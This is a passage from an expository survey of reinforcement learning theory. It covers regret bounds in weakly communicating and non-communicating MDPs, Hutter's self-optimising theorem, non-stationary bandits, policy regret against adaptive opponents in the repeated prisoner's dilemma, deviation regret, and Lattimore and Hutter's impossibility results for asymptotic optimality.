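An agent also does not need a finite diameter. If it starts on a slope that it can only slide down, the diameter is infinite, but the agent has no reason to go back up. Bartlett and Tewari (*REGAL*, 2009) therefore work with weakly communicating MDPs, which may include states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does.

They replace the diameter with the span of the bias. The bias of a state is the total reward that an optimal agent gains or loses, relative to $\rho^*$ per step, by starting there, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 0.9, and one action there leads with probability 0.01 to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 forever. The diameter is infinite because the agent can't return from state 2 to state 1. But an optimal agent that starts in state 1 loses 0.1 per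 step for an average of 100 steps, so the span is 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter.

Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm resembles UCRL2, but restricts its choice of optimistic MDP to those with span at most some number $H$. If the true span is also at most $H$, its regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms. The agent must therefore know beforehand roughly how much reward it can lose by being in a bad state.

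Unreachable states cause a different difficulty, which *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) traces to the way people describe tasks. In a standard taxi-driving problem, the state combines the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination, and 100 of the 500 combinations can never occur. UCRL2 assigns the maximum reward to any state it has never visited, and its margins of error never rule out a small chance of reaching that state. It therefore keeps searching for these states, and its regret grew linearly in the paper's experiments.

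The paper's own algorithm, TUCRL, treats a transition to an unvisited state as impossible once the agent has tried the action more than about $\sqrt{t/SA}$ times without seeing it. With ten states and ten actions, that is 100 tries at step one million. The threshold rises with time, so the agent keeps coming back to check. After an initial phase, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, with factors that depend only on the size and diameter of the reachable part. The theorem assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes the example of the two doors. It therefore covers less than the paper's description of TUCRL as efficient in any finite MDP.

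The repeated checks are unavoidable. Fruit and colleagues consider a state in which one action gives a reward of ½, and the other gives 0 but leads with probability $\varepsilon$ to a state where the agent can earn 1 at every step. The second action is better in the long run if $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, but if $\varepsilon$ is 0, each try just loses a reward of ½. They prove that no algorithm can both keep its regret growing no faster than a power of $\ln T$ when $\varepsilon = 0$ and, for every positive $\varepsilon$, bring its regret below $T/6$ within a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

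An agent that makes only $\ln T$ attempts in $T$ steps tries about 14 times in its first million steps. If each attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$, all 14 fail with probability 87%. The agent would need about $10^{43}$ steps to make 100 attempts. To find slow exits in reasonable time, an agent therefore has to keep testing walls that may have no exit.

### Where the bounds stand

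UCRL2's upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) used tighter margins to reduce the upper bound to order $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (Zhang and Ji, 2019) had already matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors for very large $T$, but nobody knows how to run its algorithm efficiently.

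*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm that achieves the optimal rate with the span in place of $D$ and does not need to know the span. Bartlett and Tewari had claimed a somewhat weaker bound for an algorithm that also did not need to know the span, but Fruit and colleagues found a major flaw in the proof.

An algorithm with an optimal rate may take a very long time to reach it. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) compares algorithms by their burn-in, the number of steps before the optimal rate holds. The burn-in is of order $\text{span}^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ for Boone and Zhang's algorithm and $\text{span}^2S^3A$ for the paper's own. If the span, $S$ and $A$ are all 10, it falls from $10^{70}$ steps to $10^6$, ignoring constants and logarithms.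 The paper also proves that no algorithm can bring the terms responsible for the burn-in below $\text{span}^2SA$ without knowing the span in advance. The leading term is therefore settled up to logarithms, and the remaining gap in the other terms is at most a factor of $S^2$.

An agent with low total regret can still behave badly for long stretches. UCRL2 ends an episode only when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, so an agent that retests a bad action after 500 tries may take it 500 more times before reconsidering. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, prove that under such rules the regret during a late test grows linearly with the test's length. They replace doubling with a proportional increase that shrinks over time, which makes this regret logarithmic and leaves the overall guarantees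 mostly intact. Their proof covers MDPs in which every policy reaches every state, and communicating MDPs if the agent knows which transitions are possible.

### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

All these algorithms learn by returning to the same states, but in a general environment no history ever repeats. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, asked what can replace this for a Bayesian agent. Let $\pi^\xi$ be the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$ of an environment class $\mathcal M$. Suppose we can choose a policy $\tilde\pi_t$ for each step $t$ so that, for every $\nu$ in $\mathcal M$ and whatever actions the agent has taken before,

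$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Then, with no further conditions on the class, the gap for $\pi^\xi$ in the true environment also tends to zero with probability 1. Hutter calls policies with this property self-optimising.

The proof rests on the fact that the value of any policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidate environments, $V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,V^\pi_\nu$, where $w_\nu(h)$ is the weight of $\nu$ after the history $h$. For the true environment $\mu$,

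$$w_\mu(h)\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu\big).$$

The first inequality holds because the added terms are never negative, and the second because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi^\xi$. The right-hand side tends to zero by assumption. The Bayesian agent's gap is at most the right-hand side divided by $w_\mu(h)$, so it also tends to zero if $w_\mu(h)$, the weight of the true environment, stays bounded away from zero. This happens with probability 1, because the ratio of the initial weight to the current one, $w_\mu/w_\mu(h)$, never rises in expectation. For the same reason, the chance that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1 in 100.

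The same argument bounds regret for an agent with a fixed lifetime. If some policy has regret of at most $\Delta$ in every environment of the class, the Bayesian agent's regret in $\mu$ is at most $\Delta/w_\mu$. If $\mu$ has an initial weight of 1/1,024, the bound is $1{,}024\Delta$.

Applying the theorem requires a suitable comparison policy, and a simple one is enough. Hutter gives one for MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. He calls these MDPs ergodic, but for finite MDPs the condition is the same as being communicating. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps can act at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimate the transition probabilities and then follow the policy that looks best. If $m$ is a million, it acts at random for 10,000 steps, or 1% of its life, and its estimates are then off by about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, also 1%. The average loss shrinks like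 $m^{-1/3}$, which is slower than UCRL2's rate of about $m^{-1/2}$ but fast enough for the theorem. The theorem therefore covers any countable class of communicating MDPs, such as those with rational transition probabilities.

With discounting, the agent must be able to start such a learning phase at any age and lose only a negligible share of its remaining value, so its effective horizon has to grow. The condition is that the ratio of successive discount weights tends to 1, which holds for weights of $1/t^2$ but not for geometric discounting. In the first section's example, geometric discounting keeps the threshold for trying the untried arm B at 1/11 forever. With discount weights of $1/(t(t+1))$, the threshold is $1/(t+2)$ at step $t$ and falls to zero. From step 99 onwards, an agent that gives a weight of 1/100 to the case where B is better expects more value from trying B than from ignoring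 it forever, so it eventually tries B.

For the class of all computable environments, the theorem's premise is false. The class contains the two doors with the option to wait, and after any amount of waiting, any policy's gaps in the two environments add up to 1, so no choice of $\tilde\pi_t$ can make both gaps vanish on that history. The premise has to hold only on the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces, but Hutter notes that these are hard to characterise, so in practice one has to prove the premise for all histories, and the theorem therefore implies nothing about AIXI.

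### Value-stable environments

Many environments are neither finite MDPs nor able to ruin an agent for good. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, look for a condition that covers these too. They compare an agent that acts arbitrarily for $k$ steps and then learns the rules with one that has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the late starter can catch up except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. Formally, after every history $h_{<k}$ there must be a policy $\pi$ with

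$$P\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n}\big(r^*_i - r^\pi_i\big) > d(k,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon \;\Big|\; h_{<k}\Big) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $r^*_i$ is roughly the expected reward of the agent that was right from the start, $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ tends to zero as $k$ grows, and the failure probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ have a finite sum over $n$. The same $d$ and $\varphi$ must serve for all histories.

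For every countable class of value-stable environments, they construct a policy whose average reward converges to the best possible in each environment in the class. The policy acts on one hypothesis about the environment and occasionally tests another that would allow a higher average reward. If the test fails, the lasting loss of reward is only $d(k,\varepsilon)$, which vanishes in the average.

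Finite communicating MDPs are value-stable because the reward lost while catching up does not grow with $k$. Value-stability does not require the environment's rules to stay fixed. The bandit that swaps its arms after step 1,000 is value-stable because both arms are always available, and the same is true of bandits that swap at any other step. If the payout probabilities are rational, these bandits form a countable class, and one policy learns all of them.

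Ryabko and Hutter also describe a ladder of infinitely many slot machines, on which the agent can play the current machine, climb one rung or go down. If going down always takes the agent straight to the bottom, the environment is value-stable, although in general no finite MDP can represent it. If the agent can descend only one rung at a time and only the bottom machine pays, an agent that has climbed 1,000 rungs needs 1,000 steps to get back. It can still recover, but the environment is not value-stable.

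The condition is fairly tight. If the reward lost in catching up may be as large as $k$, some countable classes have no policy that reaches the best average in every environment. Learning can also fail when the class is uncountable. Predicting a fixed sequence is a value-stable task for every sequence, but every predictor errs at every step on some sequence, so no predictor can learn all of them.

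When some mistakes are permanent, Ryabko and Hutter use a weaker target, the average reward that an informed agent could still guarantee after the worst possible beginning. Under a similar stability condition, one policy reaches this level in every environment of a countable class. In the example of the two doors, the level is 0, and every policy reaches it.

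## Environments that drift and opponents that react

One policy can learn every bandit whose arms swap once, because a single swap hardly affects the average reward over a long enough run. If the arms keep swapping, the agent has to keep checking for swaps, and its losses depend on how often they happen.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of ½. Arm B gives 0 at first, but now and then it rises to 1, stays there for a while and falls back to 0. An agent that is playing A can't see B rise, so it has to check B from time to time. If losses are measured in units of ½, the agent loses one unit each time it checks B while B is at 0, and one unit on every step it plays A while B is at 1. When B falls, the agent loses only one unit, because it is playing B at the time and sees the drop immediately.

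If the agent checks every $k$ steps and B rises $L$ times in $T$ steps, the agent makes about $T/k$ checks and misses up to $k$ steps after each rise. Leaving out the falls, its loss is at most about

$$\frac{T}{k} + Lk,$$

which is smallest at $k = \sqrt{T/L}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{LT}$. With 10,000 steps and 4 rises, the agent should check every 50 steps, and loses about 400 units. With 2,500 rises it should check every second step, and the bound is 10,000 units, or one per step. An agent that never checks at all cannot lose more than that. The guaranteed loss per step vanishes if $L$ grows more slowly than $T$, but not if $L$ is proportional to $T$, so learning here needs a limit on the amount of change.

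### Variation budgets

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. If $\mu^k_t$ is the mean reward of arm $k$ at step $t$, the variation budget $V_T$ is an upper limit on

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\big|\mu^k_{t+1}-\mu^k_t\big|.$$

The means may drift slowly or jump, as long as the sum stays within the budget. Regret is measured against an oracle that knows the means and pulls the best arm at every step. For $K$ arms, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee is of order

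$$(KV_T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that is logarithmic in $K$. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret.

The lower bound comes from environments that change often but only slightly. In one example, a million steps are divided into 100 blocks of 10,000. In each block, one arm, drawn at random, gives a reward with probability 0.51, and the others do so with probability 0.5. The total variation is at most about 1. To tell 0.51 from 0.5, an agent needs on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ pulls, so the block is over by the time it has found the better arm. The agent therefore loses on the order of 0.01 per step, or 10,000 over the whole run. In a stationary bandit, the loss is on the order of $\sqrt T$, or 1,000. When the number of changes is small, fixed and given in advance, algorithms can also achieve order $\sqrt T$, however large the individual changes are.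 Many small changes are worse for the agent than a few large ones because small changes take longer to detect.

Besbes and colleagues reach the upper bound by restarting Exp3, an older bandit algorithm, after every block of about $(K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ steps. Exp3 favours arms with high estimated rewards but keeps trying the others, and each restart discards its estimates. With two arms, a million steps and a budget $V_T$ of 1, a block has about 11,000 steps. With a budget of 8, it has about 2,800. Longer blocks provide more data for estimating rewards, but more of that data is out of date.

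In simulations with two arms and up to 40,000 steps, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew like $T^{0.70}$ for a constant budget of 3, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. With a budget of $3\sqrt T$, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83, so these runs were probably too short to show the limiting rate.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that optimistic bandit algorithms also achieve the optimal order of regret if they reset periodically, use only a sliding window of recent data, or give old data less weight. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm must be given the budget to choose the length of its blocks. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) compares two algorithms that are not given the budget. In its simulations, the one that adjusts its window as it runs had much lower regret than the one with a preset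 window.

The size of the budget depends on how one describes the arms. The coin-toss arm from the first section has a variation of about $T/2$ if one treats each toss as setting a new mean of 0 or 1, but zero if one treats the mean as a constant ½.

In an MDP the transition probabilities can change too. One remedy is to restart UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section, every $\Delta$ steps. Ignoring logarithms, a block without a change costs at most order $DS\sqrt{A\Delta}$, where $D$ is now the largest diameter the MDP ever has. Each of $L$ changes spoils at most one block, at a cost of at most $\Delta$. The total is of order

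$$DS\,T\sqrt{A/\Delta} + L\Delta,$$

and if $\Delta$ is proportional to $(T/L)^{2/3}$, the regret grows like $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The argument needs $D$ to stay bounded. If one of the changes closes the only way out of a low-reward state, the agent gains nothing by starting to learn afresh inside it.

### An opponent who never forgives

In the cases so far, the environment changed in the same way whatever the agent did. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) distinguish this in *Position* from change that the agent causes. For example, when the ride-hailing company Lyft's matching algorithm sends a driver to a rider, it moves the driver, which changes which matches are possible next. Other learning agents also react. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that such agents make the environment non-stationary for one another just by learning.

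The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple case. In each round, the agent and its opponent choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two possible opponents both start by cooperating. The copier then repeats the agent's previous move, a strategy better known as Tit-for-Tat. The unforgiving opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever.

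Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 3,000 against either opponent, and one that always defects earns $5 + 999 = 1{,}004$. The opponents differ only in how they respond to an agent that defects and then returns to cooperating. Suppose the agent defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Against the copier it gets 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 2,999, one less than by always cooperating. Against the unforgiving opponent it gets 5 and then 0 in every later round. The best it can do after its first defection is to keep defecting, for a total of 1,004, which is 1,996 less than it would have earned by always cooperating.

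Testing how the opponent reacts to defection would be worthwhile if the opponent might cooperate whatever the agent does, since defecting would then earn 5 per round. Until the agent defects, it can't distinguish this opponent from the unforgiving one, so it faces the same problem as in the two-doors example, except that it can delay its choice. Suppose the agent first defects in round $n$ and defects from then on. Against the unconditional cooperator, it loses $2(n-1)$ compared with constant defection. Against the unforgiving opponent, it loses $2(T-n)-2$ compared with constant cooperation. The two losses add up to $2T-4$ whatever $n$ is, and to $2T$ if the agent never defects, so the expected loss is at least $T-2$ against at least one of the opponents.

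If the opponent is either the unconditional cooperator or the copier, the agent can find out which by defecting once, cooperating once and seeing how the opponent responds. This lowers its total payoff by 1 unit against the copier and by 2 against the cooperator.

### Ordinary regret and policy regret

Much of the literature on bandits and repeated games uses a different definition of regret from the one in the first section. It asks how much more the agent would have earned with some constant action, given the moves that the opponent actually made. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward at step $t$ as a function of all the agent's actions so far. The ordinary regret is

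$$\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

If the agent always defects against the unforgiving opponent, the opponent cooperates once and then defects 999 times. Against that fixed list of moves, constant cooperation would have earned 3 and constant defection 1,004, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero. An agent that always cooperates faces 1,000 cooperative moves and earns 3,000. Constant defection against those same moves would have earned 5,000, so its ordinary regret is 2,000. The cooperating agent earns about three times as much but has higher regret, because ordinary regret is calculated as if the opponent would have kept cooperating after the agent defected.

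Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, observe that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent into a response that makes all actions equally bad. They propose policy regret, which lets the opponent react to the alternative as well:

$$\max_a\;\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a,\dots,a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big].$$

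The constant cooperator now has a regret of 0 and the constant defector 1,996. If the agent's actions don't affect the opponent, as with the weather, the two definitions are equivalent. The regret from the first section is also a policy regret, but it compares the agent with all policies instead of only the constant actions.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. For any agent, there is some action $y$ that it chooses first with positive probability $p$. An opponent can give the worst possible reward from then on if the agent starts with $y$, and the best possible reward otherwise. On average, the agent then earns about $pT$ less over $T$ steps than if it had always played any one action other than $y$. Its ordinary regret is zero because its actions after the first step don't affect the rewards.

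Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. If an agent's last two actions were the same, it earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. The best plan is never to switch, which earns about 500 in 1,000 rounds. But in almost every round, switching in that round alone would have earned 1, so the ordinary regret is also about 500. An agent can keep its ordinary regret sublinear only by earning almost nothing.

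The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-regret algorithms, such as Exp3, whose play would barely change if the opponent made a few different moves. Two such players still drift towards mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and earn only 1 per round. Neither has much policy regret, because the other would hardly have responded to cooperation.

### Opponents with short memories

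Arora and colleagues also have a positive result. Suppose the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's current action and its last $m$. The copier has $m = 1$, whereas the unforgiving opponent has an unlimited memory. The agent can then take an ordinary bandit algorithm and slow it down. It plays each action the algorithm chooses for $\tau$ steps in a row and reports only the average reward back to the algorithm. After the first $m$ steps of a batch, the opponent behaves as if the agent had played that action all along, so only those $m$ steps are misleading. If the original algorithm has ordinary regret $R(J)$ after $J$ rounds, the slowed-down version has policy regret of at most

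$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Exp3's ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt J$, so the best batch length is proportional to $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a million rounds, $m = 1$ and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a batch has about 47 rounds and the policy regret bound is about 43,000. In the original payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantees at least about 2.8 per round against the copier, where constant cooperation earns 3. Arora and colleagues left open whether a faster rate was possible. According to the 2018 paper, Dekel and others later ruled this out by proving a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$.

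The agent does not need to know $m$, but the theorem requires batches longer than $m$. For an agent that plays only 1,000 rounds, an opponent that retaliates for 1,000 rounds is as bad as one that retaliates forever, just as a very slow escape was as bad as a trap.

If the opponent's rule never changes, the agent could also treat its own last $m$ actions as the state of an MDP. It can reach any such state in $m$ steps, so the MDP is communicating. But the number of states grows exponentially with $m$, and two actions with $m = 10$ already give 1,024 states. Slowing down avoids this growth, but the agent then competes only with constant actions.

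De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had earlier used a similar idea for an agent that chooses among several strategies, which they call experts. Their algorithm works in phases:

1. In phase $i$, it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$. Otherwise it picks the one with the best average so far.
2. It follows this expert for $n$ rounds if this is the $n$th time it has picked it.
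3. It updates the expert's average using only the rewards actually received while following it.

The growing phases matter even against the copier. With phases of one round, an agent gets 0 when it switches from defecting to cooperating and 5 when it switches back, so defection looks far better. With phases of ten rounds, it averages 2.7 per round after switching to cooperation and 1.4 after switching to defection.

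The algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as what the best expert could have earned alone, if the opponent is "flexible" towards every expert. An opponent is flexible towards an expert if the expert's average reward over a long phase approaches the same limit, at a certain minimum speed, whatever happened before the phase. The copier meets this condition, with limits of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The unforgiving opponent violates it, because constant cooperation earns 3 per round if the agent has never defected and 0 if it has. De Farias and Megiddo's own counterexample is an opponent that becomes beatable only if the agent's first $s$ moves match a secret string.

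Flexibility allows an opponent's memory to fade gradually instead of ending after $m$ steps, but the guarantee does not include a rate. Both conditions, like value-stability in the previous section, ensure that whatever the agent has tried, it can later recover nearly what it would otherwise have had.

### Judging an agent that never stops learning

If arm B's payoff keeps rising and falling, the agent can never stop checking which arm is better. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. Kumar et al. (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent with limited computing power may have reason to keep adapting even in a stationary environment, and that its regret per step typically does not fall to zero.

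Such problems occur in practice. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a system that suggests code to programmers. It handles over 400 million requests a day and collects data for one and a half to two hours before each update. Continued learning cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. A bad suggestion distracts a programmer only for a moment, so experiments do little harm.

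How should one score an agent if there is no final policy to compare it with? Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose deviation regret. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with a fixed policy. At every step, one compares the discounted reward $G$ that the agent can expect over the next $H$ steps with the reward $G^\phi$ it could expect over the same steps if it applied the deviation, and then averages the differences:

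$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(G^{\phi}(h_{<t}) - G(h_{<t})\Big).$$

The agent does well if, for every deviation in some chosen set, this average does not stay above zero. Each comparison starts from the history the agent actually produced. If the set included the optimal policy and $H$ were infinite, the criterion would amount to weak asymptotic optimality.

The three kinds of regret differ in the prisoner's dilemma. The table covers 1,000 rounds, and the alternatives are always cooperating and always defecting. It gives deviation regret per round, for $\gamma = 0.9$ and an unlimited horizon.

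| Agent | Opponent | Ordinary regret | Policy regret | Deviation regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Copier | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | Copier | 0 | 1,996 | 17 |
| Always cooperates | Unforgiving | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defects | Unforgiving | 0 | 1,996 | 0 |

A defector facing the copier has positive deviation regret because it could still restore cooperation but doesn't. If it faces the unforgiving opponent instead, it has nothing left to gain after the first round. Elelimy and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, an agent in a state with a reward of 2 per step can switch to a state with a reward of 1, and can later switch back. Each switch gives a reward of −10. With $\gamma = ½$, an agent that has mistakenly moved to the lower-reward state should stay there, and they see no sense in penalising its later behaviour forever for a choice it can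 no longer profitably reverse. If $\gamma$ is above 11/12, switching back is worthwhile, and an agent that stays has positive deviation regret.

Elelimy and colleagues raise several objections themselves. One is that deviation regret does not rank agents. Suppose an agent's first action decides whether it will play rock-paper-scissors forever against someone who always chooses rock, or Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to pick the easy game gets more reward than an excellent learner that picks Go, but comparing their deviation regrets is not meaningful because they refer to different situations. They accept this objection, but reply that ranking the agents by one uninformed choice would make no more sense.

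Another objection is that an agent could score well by going somewhere with nothing to learn. The proposed answer is to let the horizon $H$ grow slowly, so that the agent eventually has regret for not leaving. This works if the agent can leave. Behind the bad door it cannot, and its deviation regret is zero for any horizon.

The measure can show that a better policy was within the agent's capacity, which a falling reward alone cannot. Elelimy and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a simulated swimming robot for 50 million steps without resets. In all ten runs the agent learned for a while and then failed, within about 20 million steps. Earlier versions of its network would nearly always have done better from the same point. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a testbed for such agents, in which they see only part of a large world.

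An agent in a real environment cannot rerun the past with a different policy. Elelimy and colleagues prove that it can still estimate deviation regret from a single run by reweighting the rewards, if it takes every action with probability at least $c$ at every step. The weights can be as large as $c^{-H}$, which is about four million for two equally likely actions and a horizon of $H = 22$ steps, so the estimate may need a very large amount of data. Meeting the condition is also dangerous, because constant random exploration eventually provokes the unforgiving opponent, just as it leads into traps.

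## A reward that appears only after a long run of bad actions

The learning guarantees so far all depend on some limit on how the environment can change or how long a mistake can matter. Lattimore and Hutter drop these limits and assume only that the environment is deterministic and computable, meaning that a program can calculate each percept from the history and the latest action. A deterministic policy cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in all such environments. Weak asymptotic optimality is possible only if the agent is not too far-sighted, and only for policies that no computer can run.

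None of the proofs uses a trap. The agent has the same two actions, "up" and "down", at every step, and nothing it does permanently prevents it from getting the highest reward.

### Two environments that look the same

The impossibility proofs share a pattern:

1. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.
2. Then $\pi$ does well in one particular simple environment $\mu$. This limits how often it can take actions that are bad in $\mu$.
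3. Construct another environment $\nu$ that responds to everything $\pi$ does exactly as $\mu$ would, but gives a higher reward for something $\pi$ does not do.

A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces one fixed history, and $\nu$ has to agree with $\mu$ only along that history. So in $\nu$ the agent receives the same percepts and takes the same actions as in $\mu$, and it never finds the higher reward.

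The untried arm in the first section was a simple case of this, but there the agent could have learned everything from a single pull. Here the higher reward may become available at any time, and the agent can discover it only through a run of bad actions.

### Why strong optimality fails

Let the discount factor be 0.9. In $\mu$, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0, so the best value is ½. If the agent plays "down" three times in a row, its value at the start of the run is at most $0.9^3 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.36$, more than 0.13 below the best. If it keeps making such runs, however rarely, this gap does not converge to zero. A strongly optimal policy must therefore eventually stop making them. Let $T$ be a step after the last one.

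The environment $\nu_T$ is the same as $\mu$ before step $T$. From then on, the third "down" in a row earns a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". An agent that starts playing only "down" at step $T$ or later receives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which has a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The policy $\pi$ never again plays "down" three times in a row, so neither its rewards nor its value can exceed 0.5. The gap between the two values is at least 0.31 at every step from $T$ onwards.

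The environment $\nu_T$ is computable because its program can contain the number $T$, even if nobody could work out $T$ by studying the policy.

For other discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter set the length of the run to the smallest number of steps that carry more than a quarter of the remaining weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, two steps carry 19% and three carry 27%, so the run lasts three steps. This choice always gives a gap of at least 1/8 at the start of each run in $\mu$, and of at least 1/4 at every late step in $\nu_T$. The program for $\nu_T$ has to calculate the length of the run, so the discount function must be computable. Lattimore and Hutter think some incomputable discount functions probably allow strong optimality, but expect these to be pathological.

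A policy can be quite good without being strongly optimal. Suppose a policy tests "down" by playing it three times in a row starting at steps 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and switches to "down" for good if it ever receives a reward of 1. In $\mu$, it loses 1.5 units of reward per test, or 27 units over the 18 tests in the first million steps. In $\nu_T$, it finds the higher reward soon after step $2T$ at the latest. Its regret per step vanishes in $\mu$ and in every $\nu_T$, so these environments form a learnable class, and the policy is weakly optimal in all of them. It is not strongly optimal because the gap in $\mu$ is 0.13 at the start of every test. If it stopped testing, it would lose at least 0.31 forever in every $\nu_T$ whose $T$ comes after the last test.

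Orseau had already shown that AIXI stops exploring in some environments and so fails even the weak criterion. The new theorem covers every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not. The paper's abstract states the result for all agents, but Leike stresses that it holds only for deterministic ones. A policy that makes a fresh random choice at every step can keep the probability of a test low each time and still test infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) later used this method in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to achieve strong optimality for agents with a bounded horizon.

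### An environment that rewards the opposite action

Weak optimality allows the agent to keep testing, but no computable deterministic policy achieves it. For any such policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's program on the history so far to compute the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent earns 0 at every step, while an agent that always took the other action would earn 1. The gap is 1 throughout, whatever the discount function.

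Suppose the agent repeats an action that earned a reward of 1 and otherwise switches. It plays up, down, up, down, while the environment rewards down, up, down, up. An observer would soon notice that the opposite action is always rewarded, but an agent that noticed this and reversed its choices would have a different policy, and would fail in the same way in a different environment.

The environment is computable because the policy is. It amounts to playing matching pennies against an opponent who has a copy of the agent's program. This argument does not apply to an incomputable policy such as AIXI, because an environment that had to run it would not be computable and would fall outside the class.

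Lattimore and Hutter take the construction from Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which uses it against computable predictors. For any such predictor, there is a computable sequence of bits in which it gets every bit wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. This program is longer than the predictor's own by only a constant number of bits.

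### When the horizon grows with age

If the agent is far-sighted enough, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, even an incomputable one. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$ from the first section, which add up to $1/t$ from step $t$ on. Half of the remaining weight therefore falls on the next 1,000 steps at age 1,000, and on the next million at age one million.

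In $\mu$, "up" now gives ½ and "down" gives ¼. Call it a full run if the agent plays "down" at every step from $s$ to $2s-1$, for example from step 1,000 to step 1,999. At step $k$ of this run, the "down" actions still to come carry a share $1-k/(2s)$ of the remaining weight, and each of them loses ¼. The gap is therefore at least

$$\tfrac14\Big(1-\frac{k}{2s}\Big),$$

which falls steadily from 1/8 at the start of the run to nearly 0 at its end, and averages about 1/16. Since the run takes up half of the agent's life so far, the gap averaged over that whole life is at least 1/32 when the run ends. An agent that makes infinitely many full runs returns to this level infinitely often and is not weakly optimal. Spacing the runs further apart does not help, because a run that starts at step one billion lasts one billion steps.

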